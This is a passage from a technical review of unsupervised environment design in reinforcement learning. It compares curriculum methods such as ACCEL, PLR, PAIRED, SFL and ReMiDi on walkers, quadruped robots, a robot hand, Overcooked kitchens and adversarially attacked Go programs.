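ACCEL therefore gave its agents a little ability on stairs that the other methods didn't. It is harder to tell how much worse they did because stairs were new to them. Stairs was also ACCEL's worst test in the eight-parameter experiment, where training did include stairs, so stairs may simply be difficult for this walker. The two experiments can't be compared directly, because they ran for different lengths of time and one reports solved rates while the other reports returns.

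The same agents faced terrain that POET's developers had classed as extremely challenging, with stumps at least 2.4 units high, pits at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. In 1,000 attempts per agent on varied terrain of this kind, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 12%, ALP-GMM's in 2% and robust PLR's in 1%. These levels set familiar parameters closer to their limits but add no new kind of obstacle.

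Parker-Holder and colleagues also recreated six of the hardest settings that POET had solved. ACCEL's agents averaged about 3% across the six, and the best average on any one setting was 12%. These figures understate ACCEL's agents relative to POET's in one respect, because POET had solved one fixed terrain for each setting, while ACCEL's agents met a newly generated terrain on every attempt. Each of POET's agents was also trained for its own terrain.

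ACCEL's clearest advantage over POET is that it used far fewer steps. The paper gives the figure as less than 0.05% of POET's steps in one place and less than 0.5% in another, but even the larger figure means that POET used more than 200 times as many. Within its smaller number of steps, however, ACCEL's single agent solved little of the hardest terrain.

### Newer methods on the same tasks

*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) added a second score to ACCEL, based on how unfamiliar a level's situations are to the agent. The modified method, ACCEL-CENIE, beat ACCEL on five of the six walker tests, tied on Roughness, and reached about 55% of optimal performance overall. In 2022, Parker-Holder and colleagues had reported close to 75% for unmodified ACCEL. ACCEL evidently scored much lower in the newer comparison, so walker results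 from different papers can't be ranked together.

Cho and colleagues compared methods after only 10,000 updates and counted an attempt as solved if its return exceeded 230. Their method, TRACED, led on five of the same six tests and solved 36% of attempts overall, compared with 29% for ACCEL. Its mean return was 90, with a standard error of 32, so its advantage at this early stage is uncertain.

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, limited each agent to 50 training environments. In their method, SHED, the agent learns to act in one environment at a time, while a teacher learns which environment the agent should train in next. Before each choice, the teacher receives the agent's scores on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation environments. Its reward is the total improvement in those scores, minus a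 penalty if the improvement is uneven.

Training such a teacher takes a lot of computation because each of its choices requires a full round of agent training. SHED therefore also trains a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into realistic samples) to predict how training in a given environment will change an agent's scores. The teacher learns from a mixture of real and predicted changes.

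Li and colleagues tested SHED on the walker and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft safely. In Lunar Lander, the teacher controls gravity, wind and turbulence. Over five runs, SHED's agents had the highest average return on both tasks, ahead of ACCEL, PAIRED and domain randomization.

The test levels were random settings of the same parameters, so the results are evidence about learning Θ from few examples, not about transfer beyond it. The limit also restricted each agent to 1,000 policy updates, far fewer than the 30,000 in ACCEL's original walker experiment. SHED's teacher had already practised on about 2,500 environments over 50 rounds, which is worthwhile only if the teacher goes on to train many agents.

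### Four-legged robots

The broadest test on terrain so far comes from Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They compared 14 ways of choosing terrain on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. Eight parameters controlled slopes, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. The tests used seven kinds of structured terrain that no method trained on, such as stairs up, stairs down and waves. Most of these closely resemble features used in training, so they are new mainly in how the terrain is arranged.

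An attempt succeeded if the robot never fell and ended a set distance from its start. The table gives success rates on the held-out terrain for six of the methods.

| | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 53% | 30% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Domain randomization, easy levels only | 55% | 39% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| Terrain curriculum | 59% | 46% | 28% | 43% | 12% |
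| Robust PLR | 55% | 38% | 24% | 37% | 10% |
| ACCEL | 58% | 45% | 33% | 38% | 17% |
| PAIRED | 50% | 37% | 10% | 27% | 15% |

The terrain curriculum is a standard technique in robotics that doesn't estimate regret. It starts with scaled-down versions of random terrain and makes each one harder once at least half of the robots on it succeed. It had the highest average on Go1 and was among the leading methods on W01-TEK and Barkour.

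Testing only on random terrain from Θ can miss considerable differences in how well robots handle held-out terrain. On Barkour, robots trained only on easy levels and robots trained with the terrain curriculum both succeeded about 60% of the time on mild random terrain. On held-out terrain, the success rate was 28% for robots trained on easy levels and 43% for those trained with the curriculum.

The methods' rankings also changed from robot to robot. PAIRED with mutual imitation had the highest success rate of all 14 methods on Spot's held-out terrain, 23%, but the lowest on W01-TEK, Go1 and Go2. On Go2 it almost never succeeded. Gilewicz and colleagues conclude that no method leads on every robot and every set of levels, so a result from a single simulated body, such as the two-legged walker, is weak evidence of how well a method works in general.

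### Partial credit and short-range control

Driving scores look better than maze scores partly because the driving reward gives credit for partial progress. Suppose a car handles each corner correctly 95% of the time and stops for good at its first mistake. On a circuit with 20 corners, it finishes only 36% of its laps but gets through 61% of the corners on average. A reward for progress reflects the 61%, while a reward given only at the finish would reflect the 36%. The held-out tests on four-legged robots give no partial credit, which is one reason their success rates look low.

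Rewards for progress also make learning easier. An untrained agent that drives a few metres in the right direction is rewarded immediately, so it can learn useful skills from random tracks that haven't been carefully selected. This helps domain randomization in racing, but its poor results on the walker show that frequent rewards aren't enough when falls are heavily penalized and most of the terrain is too hard.

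Driving and walking also depend less on memory. The maze agents had recurrent networks, but the racing agent's network had no memory and worked from the current image. Many stretches of a Formula 1 circuit resemble parts of random loops, so good control on each stretch carries over to the longer circuit without the agent knowing its overall shape.

The four-legged robots have even less information, because their control networks receive no view of the terrain. A robot can sense a stair or a block only by its effect on the robot's body, so the same corrections may work on both. This could help the robot cross unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles, but the robot can't prepare for an obstacle before reaching it.

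## What happens when the change is of a kind no parameter describes?

The corrections that may help a four-legged robot cross both stairs and blocks could also help it handle changes that no parameter describes. If slippery ground disturbs the robot's balance in much the same way as the pushes it received in training, the robot may stay upright without having practised on it. Transfer then depends largely on whether the new factor affects something that training had already disturbed, such as the agent's joints, its sensors or the behaviour of a partner.

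### Forces as stand-ins for friction and mass

Dennis and colleagues trained hopper agents against adversaries that applied torques to the joints, then tested the agents with changed mass and friction. PAIRED's agents earned more reward than agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the second group's reward had collapsed to zero in training. The experiment had no agents trained without an adversary or with random torques, so it can't show whether PAIRED's torques prepared its agents for the new conditions or only harmed their training less than the other adversary's torques did.

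An earlier method provides better evidence. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes on chosen parts of the body, such as the hopper's foot. The adversary sees the same state as the agent and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The two take turns learning, each against a fixed copy of the other. Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force to keep the task possible.

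Each task had 50 policies, which were trained at standard mass and friction and then tested with a different torso mass, different friction, or both. Agents trained with the adversary kept more of their reward than agents trained by the same learning algorithm without one. On the hopper and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, they also did better under most combinations of changed mass and friction. Part of this lead may come from better training in general, because the adversary raised average reward even when nothing changed between training and test.

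Pinto and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a change in physics amounts to an extra force. For mass, this follows from Newton's second law. Ignoring rotation, a torso of mass m that the leg pushes with force F has an acceleration a given by ma = F + mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the torso gains a mass Δm, the equation becomes (m + Δm)a = F + (m + Δm)g, which rearranges to

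ma = F + mg + Δm(g − a).

A torso with extra mass Δm moves exactly as the original would with an extra force of Δm(g − a) on it, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the torso's acceleration. For an extra half a kilogram, this force is about 5 newtons downward when the robot stands still and about 10 newtons downward when its torso accelerates upward at 10 metres per second squared.

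Friction is harder to imitate. The ground can hold a foot in place against a sideways force of up to μN, where N is the force pressing the foot down and μ is the friction coefficient. If N is 100 newtons and μ falls from 1 to 0.7, this limit falls from 100 newtons to 70. An adversary can lower the limit by the same amount, with μ still at 1, by pulling up on the foot with a force of 30 newtons. The hopper's adversary learned to do something like this, applying forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground. But unlike a drop in μ, an upward force also supports some of the robot's weight.

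A good stand-in therefore has to be strong enough, act in the right place and respond to how the robot is moving. Pinto and colleagues' adversary could observe the hopper's motion and push on its foot. The adversary in the PAIRED experiment observed only the time step and acted on the joints. Joint torques are internal to the body, so they can push the foot one way only by pushing the rest of the robot the other way, whereas friction pushes on the robot from outside. No torque or force can stand in for a faulty camera, a new partner or a different goal.

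If the adversary can imitate the changed physics exactly, the change is one of its possible strategies, so the agent's return on the new ground can't be lower than its return against the worst adversary of that strength. A guarantee about regret doesn't carry over so easily if the adversary fixes its torques in advance. Regret compares policies under the same sequence of torques, but to imitate ice, the torques have to fit the robot's movements, so two policies that move differently need different sequences.

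In practice, the agent meets only the adversary it trained with, which may not be the worst one. Vinitsky (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that training against a single adversary did not consistently make simulated robots robust to changed dynamics, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policies. Drawing the opponent at random from a population of adversaries worked better, and about as well as domain randomization. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also uses several adversaries. Its agents, trained at a single mass and friction, handled other values better when only the adversaries currently hardest for the agent kept learning.

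### A robot hand in a rubber glove

The best-known test on real hardware is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an OpenAI project. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a controller for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, without a trained adversary. Ordinary software chose the moves to solve the cube, and the controller had to carry them out.

Their training method, automatic domain randomization, starts from one simulation calibrated to the real robot. The range for each physical quantity, such as the size of the cube, initially contains a single value. The algorithm repeatedly sets one quantity to an end of its range, draws the others at random, and counts how many moves the hand completes. The range widens at that end if the hand averages at least 20 moves over 240 such trials, and narrows if it averages 10 or fewer. By the end of training, gravity varied between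 6 and 14 metres per second squared.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the real hand on a fixed scramble of 43 moves, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. The best controller, trained for months, averaged 26.8 moves over ten trials. It got at least halfway in six trials, finished in two, and stopped one move short in another. A controller trained for two weeks with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8 moves, and one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. In all these trials, the cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the best controller relied on cameras for the angles, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished.

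A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, gives a clearer comparison. After nearly 14 days of training, controllers trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation, and those trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the averages were 2.7 and 13.3, a difference the simulation scores did not predict.

Nobody disturbed the hand in these trials. In separate demonstrations, Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the hand still managed several rotations and flips under each condition, but they did not count successes. The demonstrations therefore show that the controller could keep working, but not how often it did or how much performance it lost.

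Akkaya and colleagues point out that they never trained the controller on these disturbances. The objects involved were absent from training, but the training variations they list include something close to most of the effects.

| Disturbance of the real hand | Closest variation in training |
|---|---|
| Rubber glove | friction of the hand and the cube, and the size of the hand's parts |
| Fingers strapped together | limits on joint movement, and interference with the motor commands |
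| Pokes with a pen or toy | random forces and torques on every piece of the cube |
| Blanket over the hand and cube | noise in the estimated position and orientation of the cube |

Of the four changes, the blanket is the least like anything in training. The camera system trained on varied lighting, camera positions and materials, but none of the listed variations blocks the view of the cube. However, a poor view reaches the controller as an error in the cube's estimated position, and the controller had trained with errors of that kind.

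Neural networks with random weights generated the random forces and the interference, and the researchers replaced these networks at the start of every episode. They also trained an adversary to do this, but controllers trained with the random networks transferred better to a separate set of simulations. They attribute this to diversity, since a trained adversary is stronger but less varied.

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" attributes the controller's robustness mainly to its memory. The controller is a recurrent network, so it can infer how the cube and hand are behaving during a trial and adjust. It can adapt to a glove without identifying it, as long as it detects that the fingers' grip has changed. The hopper agents in the PAIRED experiment had no memory, so a single fixed way of reacting had to suit every mass and friction.

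To test this explanation, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The average flip time eventually fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, they erased the controller's memory, drew new values for the physics, or froze a random joint. Each change slowed the flips at first, and then the controller sped up again. It dropped the cube or got stuck more often after the physics changed than after it lost its memory, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

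The researchers also trained a small network to predict from the controller's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial, but within ten seconds they were right over 80% of the time. The same method recovered the cube's mass only 50 to 60% of the time. Mass may matter less when the hand turns the cube slowly and carefully.

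Most of this evidence comes from inside the training space, because the new physics values came from the training ranges. The frozen joint is the exception, and the closest measured equivalent of the strapped fingers. Failures jumped when the joint froze, then became less frequent as memory helped the controller work around the damage. But it never did as well as a controller whose joint had been frozen from the start, and even that one never matched a controller with an intact hand.

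### New kitchens and new partners

A new partner differs from a push or a change in friction because it has a policy of its own. Researchers often study new partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, which earns both of them 20 points.

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) applied UED to this game. The free parameters are the positions of the walls, pots, plates, onions, serving points and cooks. The agents trained with copies of themselves for about 400 million steps, then were tested in the game's five standard kitchens and 32 others, many of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square room. The table gives average returns from tests in which each agent played with a copy of itself.

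| Training method | Five standard kitchens | 32 other kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Robust PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED, with a population of agents | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Trained directly on the five kitchens | 216.8 | not reported |

PAIRED's agents delivered an average of about two-thirds of a soup per episode on the standard kitchens, while agents that had trained there delivered nearly eleven. PAIRED outperformed robust PLR and ACCEL, although both had overtaken it in mazes. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of randomly generated kitchens were impossible and that many others required long, inefficient routes, so methods that depend on random levels had poor ones to select from. PAIRED's lead also depended on the agent's network. With a plainer network, PAIRED scored 0.5 on the standard kitchens, while domain randomization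 scored 2.8.

The generator can place every object in the test kitchens, so these failures don't require any new kind of change. They also make the tests with new partners hard to interpret, because an agent that rarely delivers soup with a copy of itself can't do much worse with a stranger. Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired PAIRED's agents with partners from two populations of 24, which ranged from beginners to experts. The agents did better than a cook that stood still, but often only slightly better than one that acted at random.

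The researchers suspect that the training kitchens were too open and simple to make the cooks depend on each other. If so, training hardly varied the partner behaviour each cook had to deal with. Two cooks in a wide room can ignore each other, but in a narrow corridor one has to back out to let the other pass.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that disturbing this channel would help. A new partner leads the agent into situations it never met in training, such as a kitchen where the onions lie on an unfamiliar counter. Gessler and colleagues added to the training states that might arise with unknown partners, without adding the partners themselves. They concluded that insufficient coverage of states accounts for most failures with new partners in the original game, and they therefore consider that game a poor test of coordination. Such states can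 substitute for a partner much as forces can substitute for friction. Their new version adds chance events and gives the two cooks different information, so an agent may have to interpret its partner's actions as well as cope with the results.

Varied kitchens may have a similar effect, because a copy of the agent behaves differently in each one. *InfiniteKitchen*, which generates billions of solvable kitchens, reports that training in more of them consistently improved play with new partners, even though the agents had only played with themselves. The generator in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) takes its walls from the five standard kitchens and moves the objects around. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained agents by this method and tested them on their 32 other kitchens, the average return was only 0.46. Training with many object placements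 evidently didn't prepare the agents for new walls.

A curriculum can still do better than the first results suggest. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) draws on 6,000 generated kitchens, and its agents outscored every baseline in five unseen ones when paired with a program standing in for a human player. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies kitchens and partners together during training. Its tests include the five standard kitchens, 100 generated ones and human partners, all new to the agents.

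### Go programs that lost to fresh attackers

An agent can also be defeated by a new factor that arrives through the same channel that training disturbed. This happened in Go, a board game where players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger in time. One of the researchers learned to play this cyclic attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

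*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined two ways of training KataGo against the attack. KataGo's developers had started some of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved program. Both defences worked against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained new attackers against fixed copies of the defended programs.

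| Defended program | New attacker | Positions searched per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | the same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
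| After nine rounds | the final round's cyclic attack | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it searches only 64 positions per move, so even the smallest search in the table is more than it needs for that. Still, some attacks stopped working when the program searched more. The defences also increased the computation needed to find attacks, but not prohibitively. Training the gift attacker took 6% as much computation as training its victim, and training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5%.

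All these attackers place stones on legal points, as every opponent did in training. Most reused the cyclic attack, with a different shape inside the ring or a ring of a different size. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned from one did not carry over reliably to the next. The gift attack, which was new, induces the program to give up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from recapturing.

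Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. A cyclic attacker won 78% of its games against that program when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

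These tests are harsher than a change in friction, which isn't chosen to make a particular robot fall. Each Go attacker practised against its victim and could consult the victim's network while planning its moves. That difference may explain why adversarial training looks more successful in the robot experiments. Robots that had learned with a single adversary were also easy to exploit when Vinitsky trained new adversaries against them.

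A common definition of robustness in image classification requires the classifier's answer to stay the same when an adversary changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change much larger than ε, though a person would barely notice. A classifier that meets the definition can therefore still fail on the shifted picture, even though both kinds of change alter the same pixels. Robustness to one kind of change may not even predict which network is more robust to another. Tseng and colleagues review earlier studies, several of which found vision transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial changes, though others dispute this. Another found transformers more vulnerable when the changes were confined to a small patch of the image.

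## How much of the transfer is due to the adversary?

An agent can transfer to new conditions without training against a learned adversary. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, trained without one and still worked in a rubber glove. Measuring what an adversary adds therefore requires comparing agents trained with it to agents trained on random levels from the same Θ (domain randomization). Methods that select levels by estimated regret have mostly beaten domain randomization in mazes, on racetracks and on rough ground. These results are good evidence for adversarial selection only if the estimates identify high-regret levels and researchers tuned domain randomization as carefully as the other methods, but neither is safe to assume.

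### Two estimates of regret

Replay methods can't calculate exact regret, so they score each level from the agent's own episodes and the returns that its value function V predicts. One common score is positive value loss (PVL):

PVL = (1/T) × sum over t of max(Aₜ, 0),

where Aₜ = sum over k ≥ t of (γλ)^(k−t) × δₖ, and δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ).

Here T is the length of the episode, and rₖ and oₖ are the reward and the observation at step k. The term δₖ measures how much better or worse step k turned out than V predicted. Aₜ adds up these differences from step t onward, giving later ones less weight at a rate that depends on γ and on a setting λ between 0 and 1. PVL is the average of Aₜ over the episode, with negative values counted as zero.

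The other common score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level, R_max, in place of the best achievable return:

MaxMC = (1/T) × sum over t of (R_max − V(oₜ)).

PVL and MaxMC both depend on how well V distinguishes between levels. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure 0, γ and λ are both 1, and the agent solves a level with probability p, so its regret there is 1 − p. Suppose also that V stays at v throughout the episode. A success then exceeds the prediction by 1 − v and a failure counts as zero, so PVL averages p(1 − v). MaxMC is 1 − v on any level the agent has solved at least once. The table compares an agent that correctly predicts its success rate on each level with one that can't distinguish between the levels and predicts 0.8 for all of them.

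| Success rate | Regret | PVL, correct prediction | MaxMC, correct prediction | PVL, always 0.8 | MaxMC, always 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With correct predictions, MaxMC equals the regret and PVL peaks on levels the agent solves half the time. With the constant prediction, MaxMC is the same on every level the agent has solved, and PVL is highest on the levels the agent has mastered.

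### What the scores track in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that crosses a cluttered map of 11 by 11 metres using laser distance readings and the direction of its goal. They ran their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and assembled a set of 2,500, with 250 in each of ten bands of success rate. They then reran the agent on this set and compared the scores with the agent's success rate p and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability.

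MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as levels at the edge of the agent's ability. On a solvable level, a higher success rate means lower regret, so an estimate of regret shouldn't rise with success. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes these problems, because a robot that sees so little of the map can't predict its return accurately. The constant prediction in the table is an extreme case of an inaccurate value function.

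The levels that the methods kept for training show the same problem. On average, the agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts at the levels PLR had stored and 94% to 97% at ACCEL's. The average learnability of these levels was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. Randomly drawn levels also averaged 0.01 in a separate run with a different selection method, so by this measure selection had hardly improved on chance.

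### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), selects levels directly by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the agent could still improve. At regular intervals, the agent plays thousands of random levels without learning from them. SFL keeps those with the highest learnability (100 to 1,000 levels in JaxNav and Minigrid), and the agent trains on them. In some tasks, they are mixed with new random levels.

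Suppose the agent plays five levels ten times each and succeeds 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 times. Their learnability is 0, 0.09, 0.25, 0.09 and 0, so SFL selects the level with five successes. If the level with no successes is impossible to solve, an adversary with access to the exact regret would select the level with one success, where the regret is about 0.9. SFL therefore adapts to the agent but isn't adversarial in the usual sense, because it doesn't search for the level with the highest regret, and the minimax-regret theorems don't cover it.

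With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar average success on random levels, but SFL's agents did better on their hardest ones. With four robots on the same map, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization, while SFL clearly beat all of them. SFL's extra episodes added little time in this fast simulator. A single-robot run took 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for robust PLR. In a slow simulator, the thousands of trial episodes could take too long to be practical.

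PLR and ACCEL also did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC, which suggests that the score was a large part of their weakness. A variant of SFL gave the same score to every level the agent solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than full SFL but still beat the regret-estimating methods, both in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a gridworld whose rules change from level to level. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

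Regret worked well as a score when Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it. They ran SFL's procedure but scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, and sampled only solvable levels. In single-robot JaxNav, this matched SFL on both worst-case and hand-designed levels. It did poorly when they also sampled impossible levels, because 1 − p is highest where the agent never succeeds. A related score, which falls steadily as p rises but is zero for levels the agent never solves, worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. An adversary with accurate information can therefore help a great deal, but the usual regret estimates don't provide that information.

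### Worst-case tests inside the training space

Rutherford and colleagues also object to the standard tests. They argue that any set of hand-designed levels is arbitrary, and that a good average on such a set doesn't establish that the agent is robust on the solvable levels where it does worst, which is what minimax regret is meant to guarantee.

Their replacement is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst α% of cases. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels and let the agent play each one ten times. They then have the agent replay the α% of levels with the lowest success rates and report its average success on the replays. With α = 1, this is the agent's average success on its own 100 worst levels.

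The new attempts are necessary because the lowest scores are partly due to bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level. If it attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times, its 100 lowest scores will average about 58%. When it plays those 100 levels again, it will succeed in about 90% of attempts.

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomization and with ordinary and robust versions of PLR and ACCEL in Minigrid, the software behind most of the maze experiments. Most of the methods scored about the same on the held-out, hand-designed mazes, but SFL was significantly better than the rest on the worst-case levels. When the researchers lowered the maximum number of walls in the test mazes from 60 to 30, the methods scored about the same even on their worst levels.

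The tie on hand-designed mazes contrasts with the large leads over domain randomization in the 2021 and 2022 maze experiments. Tuning is one likely reason. Rutherford and colleagues first adjusted the basic learning algorithm to suit domain randomization, then used the same settings for every method. This could put the other methods at a disadvantage, but the team also tuned method-specific settings, using 270 runs for ACCEL and 90 for PLR in JaxNav, compared with 60 for SFL.

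CVaR can't replace tests outside the training space, because its levels come from the training generator, which never produces a Formula 1 circuit or a maze on a larger grid. An agent could have a perfect CVaR score and still fail on such levels. Even inside the training space Θ, 10,000 random draws miss rare layouts such as Four Rooms, so the worst sampled level may be far easier than the worst level in Θ. Hand-designed levels may be arbitrary, but at least some of them lie outside Θ.

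### How accurate regret can stall learning

An adversary with a more accurate estimate of regret would be more likely to keep returning to levels like the pair with locking doors, where some regret can't be removed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* illustrates this with T-mazes, in which a corridor ends at a junction and the goal is either to the left or to the right. The agent can't see which, and it receives 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that guesses has an expected reward of 0, so its regret is 1. The same Θ also contains ordinary mazes that give a reward of at most 0.9, so the agent's regret in them stays below 1 however badly it does.

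At equilibrium, the adversary builds each T-maze half the time and never builds an ordinary maze. An agent that guesses at junctions has a maximum regret of 1 whether it can solve every ordinary maze or none, so training doesn't push an agent that can solve none to improve. Choosing mazes by learnability has the same problem, because an agent that guesses succeeds in half its attempts at a T-maze, which gives the T-maze the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

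The paper's refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, breaks the tie in rounds. The first round is the usual game between agent and adversary. Afterwards, the agent's behaviour is fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary used, so the agent can learn new behaviour only where its observations rule out those levels. The adversary must then choose from the remaining levels. This repeats until the adversary has used every level. Each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and does not increase the largest regret on the remaining levels. That largest regret may not reach its lowest possible value, because the agent has to keep its earlier behaviour.

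The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with a series of replay memories, usually a few. It fills the first as robust PLR would. For each later memory, it rejects levels that look the same to the agent, from start to finish, as a level in an earlier memory. In the T-maze experiment, robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and its agents solved more of the held-out mazes.

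The difference is starker in a game with 64 levers. One lever pays 1 and the others −1, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which is correct. If the answer is hidden, all payoffs are ten times as large. Guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, whereas the regret with a visible answer can't exceed 2, so the adversary hides the answer. Both methods satisfied minimax regret, and both learned to guess when the answer was hidden, which is the best any agent can do. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly, while robust PLR's agent, which had almost never trained on such levels, failed.

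The paper also reports tests on four simulated robots. In some training levels, the robot had to walk while the adversary rescaled its motor commands. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows average returns for walking without disturbance.

| | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

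These experiments contain unavoidable regret by design. The paper acknowledges that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on all their levels and partly because inaccurate regret estimates hide it. Stalling therefore explains little about past scores, but it matters more in wider environment spaces, where the agent is more likely to meet levels it can't tell apart.

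### When selection teaches the wrong odds

Selecting levels also changes how often the agent meets each condition in training. This does no harm if the agent can observe the relevant conditions and adjust, but it can mislead an agent that has to guess them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a car on roads with rare, invisible ice. If a curriculum keeps choosing icy roads, the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fair weather.

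The first demonstration of the problem used a choice of fruit. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and finally eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on a given level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, so always eating it yields 2.1 on average. The agent should instead always eat the banana, which is correct only 30% of the time but gives a reward of 10, for an average of 3.

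Agents had to guess which fruit was usually correct, and letting robust PLR control this hurt them. It kept changing the answer because this raised regret, and its agents earned less than those trained with domain randomization. Selection helped when Jiang and colleagues fixed the fruit's odds at their true values and let robust PLR select only the rooms, which the agents could see. These agents learned to cope with more complex layouts than those trained with domain randomization or the original robust PLR.

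They then put black ice on the racing tracks. Each tile was icy with a probability that varied from track to track and averaged about 6%, and a car on an icy tile could not speed up or brake. The table gives mean test returns on the Formula 1 circuits for ten agents per method. "True odds" means that robust PLR selected the tracks but not the ice.

| Icy tiles in the test | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, true odds | SAMPLR |
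|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds, about 6% | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust PLR scored lowest in every row, although its gap to domain randomization in the first row is within the margin of error. It did worse because returns are higher on dry tracks and estimated regret grows with returns, so it trained its agents on less ice than random sampling did. In the 2021 racing experiment, which had no ice, robust PLR scored 193 points higher than domain randomization. The ice can't explain the whole change, because domain randomization also scored much higher here than the 341 it scored in 2021, which suggests that its training settings were better here.

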